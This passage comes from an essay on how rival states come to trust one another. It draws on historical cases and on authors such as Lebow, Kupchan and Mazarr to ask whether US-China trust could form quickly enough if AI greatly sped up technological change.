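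The Greenland dispute also weakens the realist account. American dominance may have kept Europeans from fearing one another, but in this case America itself threatened a loyal ally. Its policy towards that ally had changed after an election, which is the kind of change in motives that Patell and Guest worry about. A Chinese official wondering how a dominant America would treat a rival now has reason to be less trusting.

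### Whether trust can keep up with AI

In the British and French cases, prosperity helped but did not start the process. Once fear had eased, trade gave businesses and voters a reason to want the friendship to last, and rich countries could make concessions more easily. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, also doubts that material conditions matter most. In his data on wars since 1648, powerful states rarely fought mainly for security or wealth, and far more often fought for standing. He attributes the decline of war mostly to changed ideas. He also found no support in his data for the view that power shifts cause wars, which weakens the case of some of the pessimists.

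The evidence on how rival states become friends is thin. Kupchan's book covers 20 cases since the thirteenth century, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*. He thinks states need similar cultures and compatible social orders to become friends, which would leave the United States and China with poor prospects. But he admits that ideas about who belongs together can change, as they did for Europe's Catholics and Protestants. He also finds that dictatorships have sometimes reconciled with rivals. Brazil and Argentina began their reconciliation under military rule, a century and a half after their last war.

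Time may be the greater difficulty. About eleven years passed between the Venezuelan crisis and the last garrison's departure, and Britain and the United States took decades more to build real trust. If AI made technology advance ten times faster than usual, eleven years would bring 110 years of ordinary progress. Rivals would have more time if power shifted gradually, as Mazarr expects. But even he thinks the pledges he proposes would not be enough by themselves, because the United States and China trust each other too little.

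Trust forms slowly, but a state can make a first concession quickly, as Britain did in 1896. A concession is convincing only if an aggressive state would refuse to make it. An aggressive state that expects to dominate the world next year could safely give up almost anything in the meantime. One that expects dominance in fifteen years, if at all, would have to live with the loss, so the same concession is much better evidence of good intentions if a state makes it early.
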